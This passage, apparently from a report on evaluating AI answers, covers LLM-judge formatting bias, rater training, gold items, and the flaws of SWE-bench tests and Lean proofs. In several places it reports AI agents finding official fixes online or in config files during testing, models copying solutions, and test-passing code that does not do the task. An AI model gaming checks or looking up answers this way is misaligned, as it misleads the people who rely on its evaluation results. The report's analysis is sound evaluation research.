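An accountable grader might find similar meaning in surface cues, for example by treating a long list of references as evidence of careful research. This too extrapolates from prediction to grading, and the effect may not be general. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that in earlier experiments with auditors, accountability did not change the influence of irrelevant information. However, a 2011 paper by Tetlock and Mellers for the National Academies cites an experiment in which accountability made people more susceptible to reasoning that was superficially plausible but wrong, which is very close to the problem of a well-presented wrong answer.

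Research on performance ratings is closer to grading, although it concerns people's work and not the correctness of answers. In *The social context of accountability*, raters expected a supervisor to review their ratings, and those who knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower and less accurate ratings. Hall (2015), a review of the field, also lists flawed performance evaluations among the harms of accountability. In *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

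These results support Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown. A developer could meet the conditions by telling raters, before they read any answers, that a respected expert will ask them to defend some of their verdicts. The expert shouldn't reveal a preferred verdict, and the developer's instructions shouldn't suggest that long answers are good ones. These reviews take little time if the expert asks about only a small sample of verdicts. Writing reasons for every verdict takes much longer. Tetlock and Boettger gave participants five minutes to write about each case, while Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes in total to judge an answer.

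### Scoring the reasoning or the result

Many psychologists have recommended holding people accountable for how they reach a judgment rather than whether it turns out to be right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, with 1,850 people who forecast political events over ten months. After giving everyone the same training in good forecasting, the researchers randomly assigned them to be scored on their accuracy (outcome accountability), on how well they followed good practice (process accountability), or on both equally.

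The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and measured the error with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for someone who always gives each of two possible outcomes a 50% chance. Outcome accountability led to the lowest error, 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the mixed version and 0.330 for process accountability.

In a separate comparison, forecasters with outcome accountability scored 0.282 and those with no accountability scored 0.411. This gap is harder to interpret because the forecasters with no accountability also received no training or feedback. Training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters did about as well without it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether forecasters were randomly assigned to the two groups.

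The researchers' method of scoring the process shows how hard this is to do well. Half of the score came from measures of activity, including the number of links in each written justification, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the justifications. A developer who scored graders' reasons this way would be relying on surface cues again, because a long explanation with many links could score higher than a short correct one. The method would also be expensive, since an average of 10.8 people rated each justification.

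The one clear advantage of process accountability was that people who read the justifications learned more from them and improved their own forecasts. This could matter when an experienced reviewer makes the final decision after reading several graders' reasons.

Rules can also fail in particular cases. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) found that, in a simpler prediction task, process accountability made people follow rules too closely, while outcome accountability made them depart from rules too readily. A grader with process accountability might therefore apply a rubric mechanically to a correct answer that the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. None of these forecasting and prediction results concern grading directly. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, whereas a developer can score graders on outcomes only for answers already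 known to be correct or incorrect.

### Step-by-step reasoning in LLM judges

The order in which an LLM judge writes its reasons and verdict matters, because each token it writes depends on the text before it. The reasons can influence the verdict only if the judge writes them first.

Soumik compared nine strategies for prompting judges and combining their verdicts. The basic prompt also asked for reasoning, but not for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The other strategies were a rubric with five criteria, step-by-step reasoning, the tie rule, a reference answer, majority votes within one model family and across several, and two combinations. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

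To measure judges' preference for formatting, Soumik showed them pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose, in both orders. The score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose Markdown. The last column comes from 30 of the pairs that people also compared.

| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Chose Markdown in the 30 pairs |
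|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | – | 57% |

The human figure is a weak benchmark. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and they chose the same answer in only 53% of the pairs. Soumik excluded a third person, who had picked the first answer every time. Even so, the margin of error of about 13 points is too small to explain the gap between people and either Gemini model.

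Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown more consistently than the other strategies did. The preference score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. At a score of 0.49, a judge that never declares a tie still chooses the Markdown version about three times out of four.

The same prompt seems to have made some judges more favorable to longer answers. Soumik also tested the judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. With step-by-step reasoning, the preference for the longer version rose in four of the five judges. GPT-4o went from almost no preference (−0.04) to 0.26, and Claude went from a slight preference for the shorter version (−0.12) to 0.06. The other two increases were small enough to be due to chance. The preference may have risen because a judge that lists an answer's merits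 one by one finds more to list in a longer answer.

LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, is the best evidence here on whether verdicts improved. The combined strategy in the table merges the rubric with step-by-step reasoning, runs the prompt with the answers in both orders, and applies the tie rule.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Rubric | Step by step | Tie rule | Combined |
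|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| *Calls per comparison* | *1* | *1* | *1* | *2* | *2* |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only strategy that didn't lower any judge's score, though Claude's was the one statistically significant gain. Part of that gain may come from fewer ties, which always count as errors on LLMBar, rather than from better choices. On MT-Bench, the chatbot test, Claude declared 98 ties in 400 comparisons with the basic prompt and 14 with step-by-step reasoning, and its ties may have fallen similarly on LLMBar. The rubric didn't help reliably, and it lowered Llama's score by eight points.

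The strategies ranked differently on MT-Bench, where Soumik measured agreement with human preferences. The combined strategy raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, and hardly changed it for the other two judges. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement to 65.2% and added at most two points for any other judge. The rubric alone changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and the tie rule alone raised it by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

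Ties probably help explain why the combined strategy did well on MT-Bench and badly on LLMBar. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie. Flash and Llama declared ties in about 4% of comparisons with the basic prompt, and in 16% and 20% with the combined strategy, so they had more chances to match a human tie. On LLMBar, the same ties lowered their scores. The combined strategy also slightly raised Claude's preference for Markdown, to 0.73, so its closer agreement with people didn't come from ignoring formatting.

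The paper gives two different counts of the MT-Bench improvements that remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons. Both counts include the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Flash. The discrepancy probably comes from a third result, Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning, which has a p-value of 0.0009 in a regression and 0.004 in a simpler paired test. Only the regression's p-value is low enough to remain significant after the correction.

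With the combined strategy, Flash cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude about $0.015. A developer predicting human preferences could reasonably choose the cheaper judge, since their agreement rates, 71.0% and 69.5%, are too close to show which is better. For judging correctness, the LLMBar results favor step-by-step reasoning in a single call, where the only added cost is for generating the extra text.

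### Judges trained to reason, and reasons that follow the verdict

Soumik prompted judges to reason step by step, but developers also train some models to reason at length before answering. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* found that judges that reasoned first were harder to exploit in training, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen followed the reference answer far more often than the ordinary version. Neither result isolates the effect of presentation. A judge can be better at mathematics, or follow a reference more closely, and still favor the answer with headings when it is unsure.

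More reasoning can also help a judge argue for what it already believes, as GPT-4o did when it overruled Lee and colleagues' random false references. Putting the reasons before the verdict doesn't rule out rationalization, because a model has processed the whole answer before it writes any reasoning. It may already lean towards a verdict and write reasons to match. Researchers can detect this with pairs of answers that have identical content, like Soumik's. If a judge prefers the Markdown version and explains that it is more accurate, the explanation must be wrong, because both versions make the same claims.

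A developer can run a similar check on ordinary answers by grading each one with and without the surface cue. If the verdict changes and the reasons never mention the cue, the reasons have left out something that affected the verdict. The check doubles the number of calls, but the developer only needs to run it on a sample. The developer should also have each version graded several times, since a verdict can change between runs even when the input is the same.

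## Training raters, testing them with known answers, and warning them

Developers can also prepare raters before they see any answers. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard by having them grade examples and compare their grades with an expert's. Error training teaches them to avoid specific mistakes, such as the halo effect. Inoculation exposes people to weakened examples of misleading persuasion so that they will resist it later, while a warning only tells them what to look out for. Developers can test whether the preparation worked by mixing gold items, which are answers whose correct verdict is known, into the raters' work.

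One training session can improve every verdict a rater gives afterwards, so its cost per verdict can be low. But training doesn't supply the facts needed to check each new answer, so a rater who has learned to be careful about doses still has to look them up.

### Frame-of-reference training

This method comes from research on how managers rate employees. The trainer explains the rating scale and describes good and poor work, and the raters grade a recorded example. The trainer then shares the experts' grades, and the group discusses where their own grades differed. A developer could train graders the same way, using a medical answer that makes nine correct statements but recommends a dangerous dose, and explain why the dose makes the whole answer wrong.

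Most of these studies measure accuracy by how close raters come to experts' ratings. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), the first large meta-analysis, found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), an update with over four times as many studies, found a smaller gain of 0.50. If accuracy follows a normal curve, a randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 72% of the time with the larger gain and 64% with the smaller. The gain also depended on how researchers calculated accuracy.

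These experiments show that training can teach people the experts' standard, whatever it is. If the experts favor polished answers, the raters will learn to favor them too. A developer can avoid this by training raters on answers that a program test or a reliable source has shown to be right or wrong.

Practice may improve raters' accuracy more than explanation does. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) compared the parts of a training program with a carefully designed control. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. Explanations made raters agree more with one another but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

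Results from medical education are less encouraging. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people who examine students' clinical skills. Some found modest improvements in reliability or accuracy, while others found little change or stricter marking. In a 1980 experiment, 18 examiners received no further training, half an hour of it, or two and a half hours. When they marked the same videos again two months later, training had not significantly improved their agreement. In another study, examiners who had taken a half-day course gave lower marks than those who hadn't, which could mean better judgment or just stricter marking. *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments* (Maniar) randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none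 and found no significant effect on their assessments of trainees' suturing.

When training helped in Thampy and colleagues' review, it helped most with borderline performances. It may therefore help graders of factual answers most with partly correct answers, where they have to decide how serious an error is. This benefit may not extend to convincing wrong answers, because the grader doesn't see the error at all.

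### Less halo without more accuracy

Error training describes common mistakes and tells raters to avoid them. Researchers often judged it by whether the ratings showed fewer signs of those mistakes. A common sign of the halo effect is a rater giving one person similar marks for different qualities.

But similar marks can be correct. Suppose an essay deserves 8 out of 10 for both organization and grammar, and a rater gives it 8 and 8. After a course that warns against similar marks, the rater gives it 9 and 6. The halo statistic improves, but both marks are now wrong. The rater has learned to spread marks out, which doesn't require closer attention to the essay.

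*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. Accuracy training taught people the rating scale and which behaviors to look for, and it made their ratings more accurate. Error training reduced halo but didn't change accuracy. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training, so the advice about errors seems to have done some harm. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) had also found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy.

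*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rating errors and measures of accuracy. A developer who trains raters to ignore length could similarly be misled by checking only whether their grades still correlate with length, because raters can lower that correlation by marking down every long answer, including the correct ones.

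Raters can also know about biases and still show them. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues gave groups of 15 to 19 students different kinds of training. Those who had error training knew more about biases, but the group that received every kind of training came closest to the experts' ratings of an employee's job performance. With groups this small, the ranking of the programs is uncertain.

### Gold items

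To use gold items, a developer first establishes the correct verdicts, for example by running program tests or having several experts check the answers. The developer then mixes the gold items into a rater's queue and makes them look like the other items, because a rater who recognizes them can take extra care with only those. The developer can use the results to select raters, find those who need more training, or give feedback. Menick and colleagues selected GopherCite's raters in a similar way, by how often they agreed with the researchers' judgments.

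*Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* describes demanding rater training. A panel agreed on ratings for 24 videos of physicians in simulations. Experienced anesthesiologists attended two days of training and then received individual coaching until their ratings matched the panel's exactly on one measure and came within a point on another.

Most developers will use far fewer hours and may rely on a short test. Suppose a rater judges 20 gold items and gets 16 right. The estimated accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of

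√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.089

or about nine points. A 95% interval calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula in small samples, runs from 58% to 92%. If the pass mark is 16, a rater whose true accuracy is 70% will pass about 24% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 85% will fail about 17% of the time.

The false positive rate is even less certain, because only gold items with wrong answers count towards it. If ten of the 20 answers are wrong and the rater accepts two of them, the interval runs from 6% to 51%. Measuring one rater's overall accuracy to within five points would take about 250 gold items, or more than 12 hours at three minutes each. Twenty items are enough to identify a rater who is guessing but too few to rank competent raters reliably.

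The choice of items matters as much as their number. Easy gold items often pair a polished correct answer with a wrong one full of spelling mistakes. If every item is like this, a rater can get a perfect score by accepting whatever looks professional, and feedback reinforces the habit. The table shows the expected scores of four imaginary raters on 20-item tests.

| How the rater decides | Polished right, plain wrong | Polished wrong, plain right | Five of each combination |
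|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts polished answers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Accepts plain answers | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks the content, with 80% accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On the first test, the rater who looks only at polish scores higher than the one who checks the content. A good test should therefore include right and wrong answers in both well-written and badly written versions. Well-written wrong answers and badly written right ones catch raters who rely on polish, and the other two combinations keep raters from scoring well just by distrusting it. The developer should report the acceptance rate for each combination separately, which also exposes a rater who rejects everything.

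Researchers already test automated graders with items like these. Yin and colleagues' formatting test used only polished wrong solutions and plain right ones, while RM-Bench has a wider mix. For human raters, a developer could write a polished and a plain version of each gold answer and show them to different people. Any consistent difference in how often raters accept the two versions would then come from presentation. Five items per combination are too few to assess one rater, but 35 raters would give 175 verdicts per combination. The items should preferably vary between raters so that the result doesn't depend on five particular answers.

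Gold items also have to be about as hard to judge as the real work. One useful source of wrong answers for these items is those that earlier raters accepted but a later check found to be incorrect.

### Inoculation against misleading persuasion

Inoculation is named after vaccination. One example is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players try to win followers by spreading misinformation, and they learn six techniques for doing so, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Researchers ask players to rate the reliability of headlines before and after the game.

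*Good News about Bad News* found in an early randomized experiment that playing a game lowered people's ratings of how reliable false headlines were by 0.60 standard deviations. But players may have become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the existing data, using AUC to measure discrimination separately from caution. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that in all but two of the *Bad News* experiments, players became more cautious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In one experiment with 1,216 players, caution rose by 0.37 standard deviations and discrimination by 0.02. *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* describes four replications by separate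 teams. In each, the game lowered belief in false and true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount.

Both exceptions had problems. In the game's first evaluation, the true headlines had received wide media coverage, and many players were already sure of them. Ratings of these headlines were close to the top of the scale before the game, which makes any change in discrimination hard to measure. The other exception, a study of 1,002 people in India, found a larger improvement of 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

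Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian study online with 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination improved by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant, and caution didn't change significantly either. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably, but each test had only two true headlines and six false ones, so the tests measured each person's ability only roughly.

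Some supporters of the game responded by adding exercises with feedback. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues worked with the two researchers who had first evaluated the game to test this version in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In their experiment with 2,558 people, the game with exercises improved discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, while the game alone did not improve it significantly. The exercises also roughly halved the increase in caution, from 0.35 to 0.16. In a later experiment without a control group, discrimination improved by 0.19 and caution fell slightly.

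Feedback is probably the most promising part, but it doesn't always work. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023), some of the 282 participants practiced on many true and false headlines with feedback, some played *Bad News*, and some did neither. These groups did not differ significantly in how well they told true headlines from false ones on a final test. Practice helped McCusker and Hauenstein's raters, perhaps because they were learning a standard that applied to the next performance. Learning that one headline is false doesn't help much in judging whether the next is true. Graders are more likely to benefit from practicing a method of checking, such as redoing a calculation, than from seeing many wrong answers.

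*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also found a limited benefit. Inoculated participants were slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognizing false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but not at judging the test's three other kinds of statement.

### What a warning does to right answers

A warning is easier to give than a game, but it also risks making people reject more answers, whether right or wrong. This does more harm when most answers are right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and a warning lowers raters' acceptance of both right and wrong answers by ten percentage points. Raters then catch 10 more wrong answers but reject 90 more right ones. If only 500 answers were right, they would catch 50 more wrong answers and reject 50 more right ones.

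Jain and colleagues warned every group that used their AI assistant that it could be misleading, but the warnings didn't prevent over-reliance on its verdicts. With no unwarned group to compare against, the experiment can't show whether the warnings helped.

Among LLM judges, Gemma became much more accurate when given Yin and colleagues' warning about invented citations. A developer should also test the warned judge on right answers with genuine citations to find out whether such a gain reflects better judgment. If the warning merely makes the judge reject answers that cite references, the judge will reject these too.

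### How long training takes and how long it lasts

Error training is usually the shortest. In *Enhancing Team Strategies and Tools to Enhance Performance and Patient Safety Performance*, a study of medical teamwork, raters spent 10 minutes on common biases, 40 minutes on the meaning of the criteria, and 60 minutes discussing and comparing ratings. Giving Wen and colleagues' 45 raters the same 110 minutes each would take about 83 hours in total, more than half of the 150 hours that their human study took. That time is easier to justify for raters who will grade thousands of answers.

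Studies that retest people later have mixed results. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes two. People who read a brief text were still better at recognizing misinformation seven days later. People who played a five-day game improved at first, but the gain was gone at the follow-up.

When Rosales Sánchez and colleagues tested their students again after a month, the students had become more accurate at remembering events in a short film, but the improvement didn't depend on which training they had received. Repeating the test may have been enough to improve their accuracy. A developer who tests raters only before and after training could mistake the effect of repetition for a benefit of the training, so some raters should take the tests without being trained.

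A developer can detect when a rater's skill fades by continuing to add gold items after training ends. If one item in ten is gold, the gold items add about 11% to the rating work, and a rater has to grade 200 answers to produce 20 gold results.

### LLM judges that keep lessons from earlier cases

An LLM judge normally starts each comparison afresh. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, instead had GPT-4.1 keep a set of lessons. For each new case, the judge uses these lessons to write specific grading instructions, gives a verdict and criticizes its own work. After every four cases, it revises the lessons. In a selective version meant to save computation, the judge first compares each pair of answers in both orders and uses the lessons procedure only when the two verdicts disagree.

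The researchers tested the judges on questions about images. Pair accuracy is the share of comparisons that a judge gets right in both orders.

| Method | Pair accuracy, VL-RewardBench | Pair accuracy, Multimodal RewardBench | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 52.9% | 74.7% | 1.0 |
| Specific instructions without accumulated lessons | 52.9% | 74.2% | 2.5 |
| Lessons from every case | 64.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
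| Lessons only from inconsistent cases | 64.8% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

The selective version did best on both tests, but much of its gain came from greater consistency. When accuracy was measured with the answers in only one order, it rose less, from 62.9% to 67.6% on the first test and from 80.8% to 83.6% on the second. Learning from every case cost far more and slightly lowered accuracy on the second test.

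Unlike a rater who gets feedback on gold items, this judge isn't told whether its verdicts were right, so it could conclude that detailed answers are usually better and apply that lesson to every later case. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the judge revise its lessons only after gold items, including polished wrong answers and plain right ones, though Jwa and colleagues didn't test this.

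## Replacing the grader with program tests and proof checkers

Polished prose can sway even trained raters, but it has no effect on a mechanical check. For a program, the check is usually an executable test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares its output with the expected one. For a mathematical proof, it is a proof assistant such as Lean, software that verifies proofs written in a formal language.

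Program tests and proof checkers give exact but narrow guarantees. If a program passes its tests, it gave the expected results on those inputs. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used. Neither result shows that the tests or the formal statement capture what the user asked for.

### Three passes and a failure

Suppose a user asks for a function that identifies leap years. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a year ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. A model writes a function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4.

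| Test | Correct result | Function's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not a leap year | Not a leap year | Pass |
| 2024 | Leap year | Leap year | Pass |
| 2000 | Leap year | Leap year | Pass |
| 1900 | Not a leap year | Leap year | Fail |

If the developer writes only the first three tests, the function passes. It is wrong about three years in every 400, so 100 tests of randomly chosen years would miss the error about 47% of the time, while a single test of 1900 would always find it.

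A developer can also test a general property instead of listing expected results. For a program that sorts lists, a test can generate thousands of random lists and confirm that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the developer forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, showed that weak tests had inflated published scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems then widely used to compare models. It increased the number of tests about 80-fold, and models' scores fell because some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

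### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, also released in 2023, takes its problems and tests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem that the project's developers have already solved, along with the code from before their fix. It writes its own fix without seeing the tests. A correct fix should pass the tests that failed on the old code and still pass those that already worked, which check that it hasn't broken anything else.

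The projects' developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, so a different correct fix may fail them. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of these 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

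The tests required specific implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 problems. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. In one of these, the original fix dealt with three bugs but the description covers only one, so models that fix only that bug fail the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had other faults.

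OpenAI chose these problems because its model did poorly on them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. That share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

Tests that are too strict can also favor models that have seen the solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one problem from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

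OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers assisted by AI agents confirmed faults in 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731), while engineers, working five to a task, found faults in 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

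Some broken tasks let incomplete fixes pass, rather than making correct solutions fail, because their tests cover too little. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

The best model on SWE-bench Pro scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

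### Passing the tests without fixing the problem

Weak tests are a particular danger in security work. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs. Many tests of AI repairs only check whether the input that used to crash the program still crashes it. The researchers also ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs but passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61%, so about a third of its apparent repairs failed.

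One patch for a bug in PHP, a programming language, returned an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. This stopped the crash but also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both this patch and a proper fix passed PHP's existing tests, and only the maintainers' new test distinguished them.

Some failures in the study had causes other than model error. In one case, the benchmark counted a correct fix as a failure because the model had also written a test that clashed with the maintainers' test file. Scores also depended on the instructions. Telling the model how to build and test the code raised its success rate on bugs in C and C++ by 20 points.

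METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers whether they would accept code that had passed the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR didn't tell them whether each change came from a model or a person.

Maintainers don't always agree about what to accept, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

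The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions, so the rejections don't mean that half of the changes were wrong. The models also had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. That seems low compared with OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI examined only problems that its model found hard, and METR didn't choose its 27 at random. A change that fails an unfair test may also be too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

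Tests measure correctness less reliably when developers also use them in training, because training then rewards any program that passes, whether or not it does the task. If the tests for a leap-year program check 2023, 2024 and 2000, a model could learn to write a program that stores the right results for those years instead of applying the rule. Hiding the tests and changing their inputs makes this harder, but a model can still learn to exploit a case that none of the tests cover.

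Developers also have to keep agents from finding the answers during testing. In the Northwestern study, one AI agent found the official fix on the web within its first four tool calls. Another agent read a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch, then made changes that matched the official ones exactly.

### What a Lean proof establishes

In Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Lean translates the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing part of the proof, and Lean will accept the theorem with a warning. A reviewer should confirm that no `sorry` remains and that the author hasn't added an axiom that assumes what the proof needs to show.

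Even a complete proof can be worthless if its statement is wrong. Suppose a chatbot claims that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, which is false because 9 = 3 × 3. It offers this theorem as proof:

```lean
theorem odd_is_prime (n : ℕ) (h1 : n % 2 = 1)
    (h2 : n > 1) (h3 : n < 2) : Nat.Prime n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The theorem assumes that n is an odd whole number greater than 1 and less than 2, and concludes that n is prime. But no whole number lies between 1 and 2. The last two lines prove only that the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't apply to 9 or any other number.

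A reviewer can catch this mistake by looking for a number that satisfies all the assumptions. Other mistranslations are harder to notice. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. A formal statement can also be true but weaker than the original, for example if it covers only some of the cases.

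Some systems have a language model translate a question into formal input for other software to solve. In *VerifiQuant*, Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) identify this translation as the main source of errors in these systems. Their evidence comes from finance, where a program can run without errors and still use the wrong formula. Before calculating, VerifiQuant compares each question with a written specification of the formula, including its required inputs and their limits.

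VerifiQuant gave a number for 10.4% of test questions that had no valid numerical answer, for example because a necessary input was missing. A model that received the same kinds of checks in a single prompt did so for 27.5% of them. But VerifiQuant also gave no number for 16% of 250 questions that did have an answer.

The specifications also can't catch every mistranslation. If a loan's interest rate is 6%, the correct input is 0.06, and an input of 6 exceeds a fixed limit. But if the rate is 0.5% and the model enters 0.5 instead of 0.005, the input is within the limit, and the system relies on the language model to detect the ambiguity. If the model doesn't, a year's interest on $1,000 comes out as $500 instead of $5. These results don't show how often similar errors occur in mathematical theorems.

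In August 2026, OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript with ten mathematical results by its Astra model, along with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that no `sorry` remained in the proofs and took this to mean that every step was verified. But someone still has to read the formal statements to confirm that they match the original problems. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped formalize the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

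OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts in October 2026 with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model produced them, and many come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Experts have to check the informal proofs in full, but for a result with a complete Lean proof, they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

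### Parsers that react to formatting

Mechanical checks can also depend on presentation. A parser has to find the answer in a model's response before software can compare it with the correct one, and a strict parser may reject a correct answer because of its format.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) describes an extreme case from a small test, with artificial questions, of whether a wrong hint would make a model less accurate. The parser marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. But every answer marked wrong was correct and followed by a citation marker in square brackets. The prompt had asked for the marker, and the parser treated it as part of the answer. Once the markers were deleted, the parser marked all 800 answers correct, so the hint had only changed how often the model added a marker.

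The effects were smaller elsewhere in the study. One parser accepted only lines that began with "Exact answer:", so it rejected lines in bold type, which begin with asterisks. Removing the asterisks raised one model's correct answers from 21 to 25 in 51 attempts. In another run, an AI reviewed 12 answers marked wrong and found that six gave the right number but added a unit or description, such as "115 students", when the answer key contained only the number.

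These parsers rejected correct answers, but a more lenient parser can accept wrong ones. For some other tests, Pagadala and colleagues also accepted answers that contained the correct answer, if the correct answer was longer than three characters. That rule would accept "Paris, Texas" when the correct answer is "Paris". Pagadala and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the answers a parser rejects. A developer who has loosened the rules should also check a sample of the accepted answers.

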